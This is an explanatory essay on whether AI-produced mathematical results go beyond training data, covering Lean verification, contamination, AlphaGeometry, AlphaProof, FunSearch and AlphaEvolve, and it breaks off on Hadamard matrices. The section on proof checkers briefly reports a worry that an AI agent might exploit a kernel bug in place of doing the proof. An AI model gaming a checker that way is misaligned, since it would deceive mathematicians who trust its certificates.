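# Whether AI mathematical results show discovery beyond training data

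## What "beyond the training data" can mean

AI systems now prove theorems that no mathematician had proved, and mathematicians disagree about what kind of achievement that is. According to *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), an August essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, such systems are strong at "searching and recombining existing ideas" and weak at building deep new theory. In October, computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quoted his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, as saying that an AI proof of a conjecture she had worked on for years "invents a completely new bizarre code".

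People on both sides ask whether the systems can go beyond their training data. Training data is all the material developers use to set a system's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. It can include both machine-generated material and human data, which is material people wrote, such as papers, textbooks and forum posts.

### How the systems learn

Most of these systems are built on a language model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a language model as a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. To produce text, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and applies the function again.

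Training runs this function over an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody programs in the rules of algebra, but a text that begins "suppose that the square root of 2 equals p/q in lowest terms" can sensibly continue in only a few ways, and parameters that capture something about even and odd numbers will predict those continuations better than parameters that don't. The result of this stage is the base model. It retains some passages almost word for word, especially ones that occur many times in the training text, but most leave only a faint effect spread over billions of parameters, so nobody can simply look up whether a given proof is in the model.

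The human data are also lopsided. Liu points out that papers preserve finished proofs but omit the failed attempts and intuitions behind them. Any result that goes beyond the data still starts from human work. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) stresses that the tools depend on theories that people built and rebuilt over centuries until they reached textbook form.

Reinforcement learning trains the base model further, using the model's own attempts at problems. Developers give the model a problem, let it produce, say, sixty-four attempts, and have a program score each one, perhaps 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more probable and the steps in the others less so. If all sixty-four attempts fail, every score is the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. Nobody needs to have written down the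 argument that scored well. The attempts are training data but not human data, because the model generated them. The base model still learned from human writing, and people usually choose the problems and the scoring rule.

Human knowledge can also reach a model while it works. In research use, a model normally runs inside software that can execute programs and search the literature for it. The model can therefore be given a paper that appeared last week and was in no model's training data.

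### What a proof checker certifies

In mathematics, a computer program can score an attempt. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a proof assistant, which combines a formal language for writing such proofs with a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks every step. Mathlib, the large shared library of mathematics written in Lean, covers much of an undergraduate degree and a substantial amount of graduate material, according to Liu.

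A checker matters more for machine proofs than for human ones. Klowden and Tao (2026) observe in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that language models are designed to produce output that looks as much as possible like a correct human proof. Such output can look correct but depend on an elementary mistake. A proof checker's kernel tests whether each step is valid, regardless of how the proof looks.

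Still, "checked in Lean" is a claim with several parts. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a 17-million-line AI-assisted proof of that conjecture by going through four conditions, which Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, had set out nine days earlier:

- The formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the theorem.
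- The code compiles.
- What the code proves is that statement, and not something that resembles it.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

Only the condition about meaning needs human judgment. Suppose someone translates a conjecture about whole numbers into Lean and accidentally adds two requirements that no number can meet at once. The translated statement is then true because no number can be a counterexample, and Lean's kernel will correctly accept a proof of it, but that proof doesn't settle the original conjecture.

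The condition about independent checkers exists because kernels have had bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding such flaws, and a worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unasked. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted up to then, while several without one had failed. For most purposes, a proof that meets all four conditions settles whether the theorem is true.

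Verifying a proof in Lean does not show whether it is new. Lean applies the same check to a proof transcribed from Euclid as to an argument nobody had thought of before. Telling the two apart takes historical research, which no program does reliably.

### Four readings of one phrase

In May 2026 Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, quoted the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck, who recalled people's suspicion, a year earlier, that language models "could never go beyond their training data". Bubeck plainly thought that events had overtaken the suspicion. Castelvecchi also reported that the systems were still mostly rehashing techniques from the existing literature. Both can be right, because a theorem can be new when the technique behind it is old. At least four different things might be missing from the data:

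- The statement was absent. No text in the training data asserts the result or asks the question.
- The proof was absent. The question may appear in thousands of places, but nothing in the data settles it.
- The method was absent. The data contain no example of the idea that makes the argument work.
- The learning signal did not come from people. What adjusted the parameters was, for instance, a checker's verdicts on the machine's own attempts, and not human writing or human marking.

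The Riemann hypothesis has been in print since 1859, so if an AI proved it, the statement would already be in the training data. The proof would be new, and perhaps the method.

Whether a result goes beyond the training data can depend on whether one considers the statement, the method or the proof. As an invented example, the sentence "the first 48,271 odd numbers add up to 2,330,089,441" is true, and very likely no book or web page contained it, so a system that produces it has very likely stated something absent from its training data. But the method behind it is ancient and simple enough to teach in school. Three dots wrapped around two sides of a single dot make a two-by-two square, five more make a three-by-three square, and so on, so the first n odd numbers always fill a square of side n. The sum is therefore 48,271 times itself. Whether the proof is new depends on how literally one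 takes the word, since probably nobody had written out this particular sum, but the general argument already covered it.

Suppose the theorem stayed the same, but the training data only showed people adding odd numbers one at a time, and nobody had drawn the square of dots. A system that came up with the dots would then have found a method that was absent from the data. Whether a result is novel therefore depends on what the training data contains, and can't be judged from the theorem alone.

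A system's learning signal does not by itself show whether what it found is new. A program that knows only how to add could guess formulas for the sum of the first n odd numbers, score a point whenever a guess matches a computed sum, and arrive at n squared without using any human text. People have known that formula since antiquity. Conversely, a model that learned only from human writing might, at least in principle, find a method that appears nowhere in that writing.

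### Retrieval, recombination and new methods

Retrieval means giving an answer that already exists in the literature, even if the wording differs, whether the system found it by searching or learned it in training. Liu mentions Erdős problem #397, one of the many questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. An AI proof of it appeared in January 2026, and the problem turned out to have been set in a Chinese olympiad selection test in 2012.

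Solving a new problem with a known method is different, though an outsider can easily confuse the two. In the example of the 48,271 odd numbers, only the method existed beforehand, not the answer. Liu puts Erdős problem #728 in this class because it was open and was solved with known methods.

Recombination means reaching a new result by combining known methods. A specialist would recognise each method, but nobody had thought to use them together, often because they come from subjects whose experts seldom talk to each other. The term should not be taken as a put-down. The essay on Schneier's website holds that AI had so far got no further than recombination, but it also counts recognising an unexpected link between subjects as a form of creativity.

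A new method is an object, a lemma (a smaller result proved on the way to a larger one) or a line of proof for which experts find no precedent, even if its smallest parts are familiar. Every proof in Lean, written out in full, is a chain of elementary steps that follow a short list of textbook rules. If familiar parts were enough to make a proof a recombination, every proof by a human or a machine would be one. It is more useful to ask whether the parts are familiar at the scale at which mathematicians think, that of a named construction or a recognisable trick.

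This makes "new method" a less certain judgment than "correct proof". It depends on which experts looked, how much they have read and how well they have understood the argument. Moshkovitz remarked on the bizarre code the night after the proof came out, and said in the same messages that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. The judgment can also change if someone finds a precedent years later.

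### New to the thinker, new to history

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is P-creative, for "psychological", if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if many people had it earlier. It is H-creative, for "historical", if as far as anyone knows no one has had it before. Boden gives the example of a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her comparison is still imaginative even though Shakespeare made it first.

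For a machine, "new to the thinker" has to mean something like absent from the training data and from anything the system looked up. If a system works out for itself an argument that was already published in an old journal, and that journal was not in its training data, the result is a rediscovery, which is P-creative but not H-creative. Rediscovery can look exactly like retrieval from the outside, and telling them apart requires facts about the data that only the developer may have.

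Boden also distinguished three ways in which new ideas come about. Combining joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when physicists compared the atom to the solar system. Exploring finds new ideas within an existing style of thought, which Boden compares to driving down a lane that was on the map but that the driver had never noticed. Transforming changes the style of thought itself, and *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) gives the example of the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms. Kekulé had to drop that assumption to propose that benzene was a ring, which let chemists explore the chemistry that followed. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), a paper on creative reasoning in language models, restates the scheme in terms of search: combining changes where the material for a solution comes from, exploring changes the candidate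 solution under fixed rules, and transforming changes the rules about what may count as a solution.

Recombination is close to Boden's combining, and solving a new problem by a known method is a modest form of exploring. New methods are harder to classify, because a lemma without precedent may fit within existing number theory, while a new definition can change which questions people can ask. Boden conceded that there is no sharp line between exploring and transforming, since even a trivial rule change permits something that was impossible before, and someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or deep.

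The deepest kinds of discovery on that scale are also the least well measured. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), from a project that tests AI systems on research problems, rates discovering good conjectures, definitions and frameworks as at least as important as proving things, but proposes no concrete experiment to measure it. Tests of proving are far easier to set up.

### Degrees of contamination

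Even a test of proving can mislead if the training data are contaminated, meaning that they contain a problem's solution or much of it. Contamination comes in degrees. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a system can discover the argument with the dots. The data might contain that exact problem with its solution, or the same material in another notation or language. They might contain only a hint, such as a forum comment that reads "try drawing a square". They might contain a similar picture for a different sum, in which case the system has to notice the likeness. Or they might contain only arithmetic and the usual ways of proving things.

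A test measures memory if the solution was in the training data, but general background knowledge, such as algebra, doesn't count as contamination. For cases in between, it is more useful to ask how much of the work remained to be done than whether the problem was "in the data". Boden had the same reservation about the girl and the ravelled sleeve. The girl deserves less credit if an adult had been talking around the subject and had mentioned one or two of the key ideas.

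Tao lists the degree of contamination among the things that announcements of AI results often leave out, along with the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing cost. One remedy is to use problems whose solutions have never been online. First Proof collects such problems from mathematicians who have solved them but not yet published the solutions. Even so, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported that an online solution to one first-round problem soon surfaced, although the team had tested its questions on language models beforehand to make sure the answers were not in their training data. Such screening can miss contamination, because a model that fails to produce an answer may still have seen it in a form that the question did not bring out.

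## Learning without human proofs: AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Human proofs cannot contaminate a test if the system never saw any. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a program that meets this condition. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it to prove theorems in plane geometry at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the strongest school-age mathematicians. The program learned without human proofs because very few geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can check, which left a network little to imitate.

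AlphaGeometry and the related system AlphaProof, which works in Lean, are the obvious test cases for the idea that a system can go beyond human data because its learning signal does not come from people. The idea fits AlphaGeometry well but AlphaProof only in part.

### Adding a point

To prove that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C, AlphaGeometry first runs a deduction engine. This is an ordinary program that repeatedly applies a fixed list of geometric rules to the known facts, adding whatever follows, until nothing new appears. Here the engine runs out of new facts before reaching the proof. A small language model then proposes adding D, the midpoint of BC, which was not in the original problem.

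The engine runs again with D in the figure. Triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD, and BD equals DC and AB equals AC. All three sides match, so the triangles are congruent and their angles at B and C are equal. Because B, D and C lie on one line, those are also the angles of the original triangle.

Once D is added, the rest is mechanical. The hard part is thinking of D, since one could add infinitely many points to any figure. Earlier programs chose such points using hand-written templates.

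The engine also uses algebra, turning statements about angles, ratios and distances into linear equations and deriving what follows from them. For example, if a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, then b and d are both the average of a and c, so b = d. Chasing equal angles around a figure, a common technique in olympiad geometry, consists mostly of long chains of such steps.

### Manufacturing the proofs

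The developers taught the language model which points to propose by generating proofs and working backwards from them. A program drew random figures by combining simple constructions, such as taking a midpoint or the centre of a triangle. It produced nearly a billion sets of starting conditions, none of them from a human problem, and the engine derived every fact it could from each set. For each fact, a traceback procedure then looked for the smallest set of starting conditions that the derivation had used.

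The isosceles triangle shows how this produces a training example. Suppose the program happens to draw a triangle with AB equal to AC, then the midpoint D of BC, then three more points. The engine derives, among other facts, that the angles at B and C are equal. Traceback shows that the derivation used D but none of the other three points, so the program discards those three. The fact itself concerns only A, B and C, which can be drawn without D, so the program moves D from the problem to the proof. The problem in the training example is now to prove that the angles are equal, given that AB equals AC, and the proof begins by constructing D as the midpoint of BC. Finally, the program removes added points and reruns the engine to check that the proof needs them.

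AlphaGeometry's developers ran its data generator on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and got about 500 million examples, or 100 million after removing duplicates. About 9 million of these contained at least one added point. The developers trained a network of 151 million parameters, which was small even at the time, on the whole set and then again on those 9 million. Its vocabulary had 757 tokens, and its training data included no mathematics written by humans.

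AlphaGeometry's developers had made all of its training data, so they could search it. They found none of the 30 olympiad problems they used as a test, but they did find nearly 20 problems from an older collection of exercises and well-known theorems. A random process with no access to a geometry book had generated the data, so this is one of the rare cases where outsiders can be sure that known results were rediscovered rather than retrieved.

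Presumably nobody had ever written down most of the other theorems among the 100 million, but this kind of novelty is not very impressive. A random true statement about a random figure is new because nobody had a reason to want it, just as nobody had a reason to want the sum of the first 48,271 odd numbers.

### The score, and what the network contributed

The 30 test problems came from olympiads since 2000. Trinh and colleagues reported that AlphaGeometry solved 25 of them, compared with 10 for the best earlier method and an average of 25.9 for human gold medallists. The engine solved 14 alone and 18 with added points chosen by human-written rules. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, solved none when it wrote whole proofs. When it suggested points for the engine to add, the engine solved only 15.

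The earlier method, introduced by the mathematician Wen-Tsün Wu in 1978, translates geometric statements into polynomial equations. With B at (−1, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y), the condition that AB equals AC becomes (x + 1)² + y² = (x − 1)² + y², which simplifies to 4x = 0. The claim that the angles are equal becomes 2xy = 0, which follows immediately from 4x = 0 without using a midpoint. On olympiad problems the polynomials become enormous and the resulting proof is unreadable, but the procedure is mechanical and involves no learning.

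In April 2024, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues showed in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* that this old method was stronger than the comparison had suggested. They reran it in different software and solved 15 of the 30 problems, although they could express only 26 of the 30 in that software. Fourteen of the 15 took under five seconds each on a laptop. Running Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, without the language model, solved 21. Wu's method also solved two problems that the full AlphaGeometry had not, so Wu's method and the full AlphaGeometry together solved 27.

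*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) posed a stronger challenge by replacing the network with random choices. Its program added points at random and reran a faster deduction engine, trying up to 4,096 times per problem. It solved 25 problems this way, and 28 when it favoured points with some visible special property, such as a place where three lines happen to cross.

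| Method | Uses a trained network | Solved, of 30 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, first comparison | No | 10 | Trinh and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Wu's method, rerun | No | 15 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Engine with human-written rules for points | No | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Wu's method with the engine | No | 21 | Sinha and colleagues |
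| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Faster engine with random points | No | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| Wu's method with AlphaGeometry | Yes | 27 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Faster engine with favoured points | No | 28 | Duan and colleagues |

The last comparison is not quite fair, because the new engine ran about 20 times faster than the original and could also give two names to one point, which the original could not. With the original engine, the network helped solve eleven more problems, compared with four for human-written rules, so it had certainly learned something useful. But the score of 25 is poor evidence that it had acquired anything like geometric insight, because random choice with a better engine did as well. The score is still good evidence that human proofs are unnecessary in this area of mathematics, and the random version strengthens that evidence because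 it involved no learning.

Duan and colleagues also found that one of the 25 proofs was wrong. AlphaGeometry's solution to Problem 1 of the 2020 olympiad assumes that three points lie on a line without first proving it. AlphaGeometry used a specialised geometry language and had no small trusted kernel like Lean's to check its proofs, so an error in the engine could end up in a finished proof.

### AlphaGeometry 2

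*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor system trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems. Its language was extended to cover moving points and more kinds of equation, and it ran several searches in parallel that shared the facts they had proved. It solved all 30 of the original problems. On a fuller set of 50, made from every olympiad geometry problem between 2000 and 2024, it solved 42, while the average gold medallist would solve 40.9 and the system's engine alone solved 16.

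Unlike the original AlphaGeometry, some of AlphaGeometry2's networks learned from human mathematics before they were trained on synthetic proofs. Tested by itself, a network with this background did no better than one of the same size trained from scratch. Combining the two helped because they suggested slightly different auxiliary points to add to the diagram.

Search mattered much more. On 26 problems that need added points, the networks solved two when they gave only their most probable suggestion, and nine when they gave 32 varied suggestions with no further search.

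Even so, some of the constructions are striking. In Problem 4 of the 2024 olympiad, contestants had to prove that two angles in a triangle's figure add up to 180 degrees. One of the angles involves the midpoints of two sides and the centre of the inscribed circle, which are not closely related. A human contestant would usually use trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry 2 added one point, E, on the line from B through the circle's centre, so that angle AEB is a right angle. This creates two pairs of similar triangles that connect the separate parts of the figure, which allowed the engine to complete the proof.

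AlphaGeometry 2 may have found a new line of proof for a problem from the 2009 shortlist, the pool from which the olympiad's organisers choose. As far as Chervonyi and colleagues knew, people had solved it only by calculation or by contradiction. The system added thirteen points, most of them centres of circles that few humans would think to draw, and proved the result by comparing angles and ratios. The judgment that this approach is new rests on the developers and the geometry experts they consulted, who also credited many of the system's solutions with "superhuman creativity". The random-point results are a reason to treat that phrase with some care. A program that tries thousands of odd constructions will sometimes find one that works, and it can look inspired to a human reader because no human would have tried it.

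### AlphaProof

Random figures are easy to draw, but nobody has an equally good way to generate worthwhile problems in algebra or number theory, so AlphaProof took its problems from people. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats proving a theorem in Lean as a one-player game. The position consists of the facts established so far and the remaining goals. A move is a tactic, a short command that Lean carries out if it is legal.

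One of their illustrations is the proof that there is always a prime larger than a given number n. A tactic introduces a new number p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all whole numbers up to n. If p were no larger than n, it would divide n!. Since p also divides n! + 1, it would then have to divide 1, which is impossible, so p is larger than n. Like the midpoint D in the triangle, p is a new object introduced to complete the proof.

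AlphaProof's network, which has 3 billion parameters, takes a position in a proof and outputs a list of promising tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain. A search program uses both to decide which lines of proof to explore. Training deducts one point for every tactic, which favours short proofs.

The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then to imitate some 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. The reinforcement learning that followed required far more problems than anyone had ever written in Lean, so the team had a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, translate about 1 million human-written problems into Lean. With several attempts at each, this produced around 80 million formal statements.

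Many of the translations were wrong. On a sample of 50 olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was right 60% of the time. This hardly matters for training, because AlphaProof can also learn from disproving false statements. If the translator drops "positive" from a theorem about positive numbers, the result may well be false, but it is still precise enough to disprove. So AlphaProof received each statement with a random instruction to prove or disprove it.

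The schedule favoured statements that the system had solved on some but not all recent attempts, and it allowed a longer search after failures. Lean checked every result, and only successful proofs and disproofs went back into training. But a tenth of the material in every round of training still came from the human-written proofs in Mathlib.

This stage used thousands of Google's AI chips for a total of about 80,000 chip-days. Scores on problems outside the training set rose throughout, starting from the level of a network that had only imitated Mathlib. This rise is the best evidence AlphaProof provides about learning without human proofs, because new human proofs did not cause it. Whether such training creates new abilities or brings out existing ones is a separate dispute.

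For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept learning during the test. Gemini and simpler programs produced hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including special cases, generalisations and lemmas that might help. AlphaProof then ran its whole training loop on those variants, periodically returning to the original problem. On 258 past olympiad problems outside geometry, it solved 33.2% with two minutes of search on one chip and 43.7% with twelve hours. Training on variants raised that to 58.3%, but took an average of 500 chip-days per problem. With this training, it solved about three-quarters of the number theory problems but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

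### The 2024 olympiad

Old olympiad problems are an imperfect test because a system may have seen their solutions in training. Hubert and colleagues kept formal proofs of their test problems out of the training data and filtered out similar problems, but they concede that the web text used in training may have included discussions of some solutions in ordinary language. They avoided this weakness for the July 2024 olympiad by freezing the system before the problems came out.

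| Problem | Subject | System | Points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 | 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 7 | 2–3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | 0 | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 | 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | 0 | Unsolved |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 | 2–3 days |

According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. Only five contestants solved Problem 6. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who scored the answers with Joseph Myers, said that the systems' ability to find a non-obvious construction was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

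AlphaProof worked under different conditions from the contestants, who had two sessions of four and a half hours. Experts translated the problems into formal language by hand. Their first attempts at Problem 5 failed, and a correct translation took more than a day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator handled the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve. Some problems, such as those that begin "find all functions such that...", also require an answer before there is anything to prove. Gemini supplied 500 guesses for each of these, and the correct answer was always among them. AlphaProof could quickly refute 99% of the wrong guesses for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6.

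### The comparison with AlphaZero

AlphaProof's learning method is based on that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed only the rules, because every game of chess starts from the same position, self-play can reach every other position from there, and the opponent improves as fast as the learner.

Mathematics has no equivalent of a board game's starting position, as Hubert and colleagues point out. Lean's rules allow endlessly many true statements, nearly all of them dull, and do not determine which are worth trying to prove. AlphaProof relied on people for that choice. Its machine-generated variants of hard problems come closest to self-play, but each batch started from a single problem that a person had posed.

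AlphaGeometry made its own problems, but its network learned by predicting the engine's output, as any language model predicts text, and never from its own successes and failures. So neither AlphaGeometry nor AlphaProof learned the way AlphaZero did, by trial and error without human examples.

### What stayed human

AlphaGeometry used no human proofs and no human problems in training. People did write its definitions, its list of allowed constructions and its deduction rules, and they wrote and translated the olympiad problems in the test. AlphaProof depended on people for much more:

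- About 1 million problem statements, plus some 3,500 that experts had put into Lean by hand.
- Lean's axioms and logical rules, and the definitions, theorems and ready-made tactics in Mathlib, to which the team added about 100 elementary theorems.
- The 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib.
- The pretraining text, which will have contained a great many proofs in ordinary language.
- A curated set of 791 examples that showed Gemini how to vary a problem. Gemini, itself trained on human writing, also guessed the olympiad answers.

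The phrase "no human proofs" is therefore accurate for AlphaGeometry but not for AlphaProof. AlphaProof shows that a system already trained on human proofs can improve a great deal using feedback from a proof checker, without human grading.

AlphaGeometry's theorems can be new even though they all follow from rules people wrote, since any proof breaks down into familiar steps. But the rules limit its methods. Two of the olympiad problems that AlphaGeometry 2 failed to solve call for techniques such as inversion, a transformation that can turn circles into straight lines. Its engine has no rules for inversion, and the system cannot invent the idea and add it. In Boden's terms, it could explore a style of thought but not transform one. Hubert and colleagues describe a similar limit for AlphaProof, because competition problems use a fixed stock of concepts while research continually adds to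 it.

### What overtook them

Liu places AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof in an earlier era, when a learned model pruned a search through a narrow space that people had fixed in advance. General language models still lagged far behind in February 2025, when Chervonyi and colleagues listed OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model as solving none of the 50 geometry problems. Five months later, general models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad with proofs in ordinary English, and in 2026 their successors began to settle open research problems.

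Those successors can do far more, but they learned from large amounts of human mathematical writing. Nobody outside the companies can search that training data for a theorem, whereas AlphaGeometry's developers could search all 100 million of their training examples.

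## Finding objects a program can check: cap sets, matrices and a counterexample

An outsider who can't search a model's training data can still give the model a question that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has answered. Some of these questions are about whether a particular object exists, such as a set of points with some property. Such a checkable object settles the question once someone finds it, and a program can verify it quickly.

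Finding a solution can be much harder than checking it. Factoring 8,051 into 83 times 97 by hand takes a while, but one multiplication confirms the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call this difference a generator–verifier gap. Where the gap is wide, a system can make a million bad guesses and still succeed, because a program rejects them and only one guess has to be right.

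### Cap sets

A cap set is a collection of points, with coordinates that are all 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to zero in every coordinate. Each coordinate is added separately, and only the remainder after division by 3 counts.

Dimension 2 has nine points, and four of them, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), form a cap set. Leaving out each point in turn and adding the other three gives (2, 2), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1), so no three of the points add up to (0, 0). Any fifth point would create a forbidden triple. For example, (2, 2), (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to (3, 3), which counts as (0, 0).

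The points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 form a cap set in any dimension, which gives 256 points in dimension 8. Much larger cap sets exist, but nobody can go through every collection of the 6,561 points in that dimension. A program can easily check a single collection. For any two points, exactly one other point brings the sum to zero, so the program looks for that point in the collection. For 512 points, this means looking at 130,816 pairs.

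### How FunSearch works

In December 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system called FunSearch in the journal *Nature*. It does not ask a language model for points. People first wrote a fixed program that goes through all the points in some order and keeps each one that makes no forbidden triple with those already kept. The order comes from a short function that gives every point a priority, and the language model rewrites only that function:

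1. FunSearch takes a few of the better versions of the function from its store and puts them into a prompt, from worse to better.
2. The language model writes another version that continues the series.
3. The fixed program runs the new version, builds a cap set with it and counts the points.
4. If the new version works, it goes into the store with its score and may appear in a later prompt.

The store is divided into several groups so that one early success doesn't crowd out every other approach. A run takes around a million samples from the model. Because a few lines of code have to generate the whole set, the search favours sets with a pattern.

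In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. In dimensions 3 to 7, FunSearch only matched the existing records.

### The capacity bound

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension. If the largest cap set in dimension n has c points, the nth root of c approaches a fixed number, called the capacity, as n increases. Any cap set gives a lower bound on the capacity, because joining the coordinates of each point in one cap set to those of each point in another produces a cap set in a higher dimension. The four-point cap set in dimension 2 gives a lower bound of 2, the square root of 4.

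The record cap set of 512 points in dimension 8 gives a lower bound of about 2.18, the eighth root of 512. This did not improve on the bound of 2.2180 that mathematicians had already proved. An older cap set of 112 points in dimension 6 also gives a better bound, about 2.195.

FunSearch raised the bound to 2.2202 with a separate construction. An older method, devised by humans, combines small cap sets into one of enormous dimension by following a pattern called an admissible set, and FunSearch looked for better patterns. Its first success raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program that had produced this pattern and noticed that rotating the coordinates within certain groups of three left the pattern unchanged. They limited the search to patterns with this symmetry, which let them handle larger cases, and one of these gave 2.2202.

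In August 2025 a similar system, X-evolve, raised the lower bound on the capacity slightly, to 2.2203. The largest known cap set in dimension 8 still had 512 elements at the time. The best proved upper bound is about 2.756, so most of the gap between the bounds remains.

### The model, the search and the frame

The set of 512 points and the program that built it were both new, but it is harder to say where the novelty came from. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that their results did not depend much on which language model they used, as long as it had learned from enough code. In their view, the model used little information about the problem and served mainly as a source of varied, working programs that occasionally contained an interesting idea.

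People chose to search for a priority function instead of the points themselves, and they wrote the program that turned the function into a set. They also supplied the method behind the capacity bound and spotted the symmetry. But nobody told the system which function to write, and mathematicians who knew the same theory had not found the 512 points. The discovery probably came mostly from the search and the human-written framework together, with the model making the search efficient enough to succeed.

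In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, which applies the same kind of loop to whole programs that can run to hundreds of lines. Liu groups it with systems in which a model proposes candidates and a program scores them, and notes that they work best when the objective is a number a computer can calculate. Its developers tested more directly what each part contributes by running ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time. Results got worse when they stopped feeding earlier programs back into the prompt, when they took out the background information about the problem, and when they used only a small language model. The model, the search and what people had written into the prompt therefore all mattered. People still chose what to score in every ablation.

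### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way of multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. The standard method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice, first to 2×2 blocks and then within them, reduces the 4×4 case to 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. It evolved a search program that adjusted thousands of numbers until they formed a valid scheme. Anyone can verify the scheme by multiplying it out.

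Readers soon pointed out that 48 was not a new number. Shmuel Winograd had reached it in 1968 with a trick that computes two products at once:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

Each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products, so the trick needs two multiplications per entry, or 32 in all. The corrections x₁x₂ depend only on the row and the corrections y₁y₂ only on the column, so they can be reused across entries and add only 16 multiplications, for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 in 1970.

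Both methods assume that the order of multiplication makes no difference. That is true of numbers but not of matrices, so neither method can be applied to blocks inside a larger matrix, as Strassen's can. AlphaEvolve's scheme works on blocks, so the right comparison is with 49 multiplications. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a 48-multiplication scheme that also works on blocks and needs no complex numbers. AlphaEvolve's result was new only among schemes that don't assume order is irrelevant, and checking the arithmetic can't reveal that qualification.

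### A Hadamard matrix of order 668

In 2026, general-purpose language models began to produce checkable objects for much older questions. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. The rows ++++, +−+−, ++−− and +−−+ form a Hadamard matrix of order 4. Its second and third rows agree in the first and last places and differ in the middle two.

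A Hadamard matrix must have order 1, 2 or a multiple of 4. The Hadamard conjecture holds that one exists for every multiple of 4. The smallest unsettled order rose slowly. According to *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026), it was 268 in 1977, 428 from 1985, and then 668 for about twenty years.

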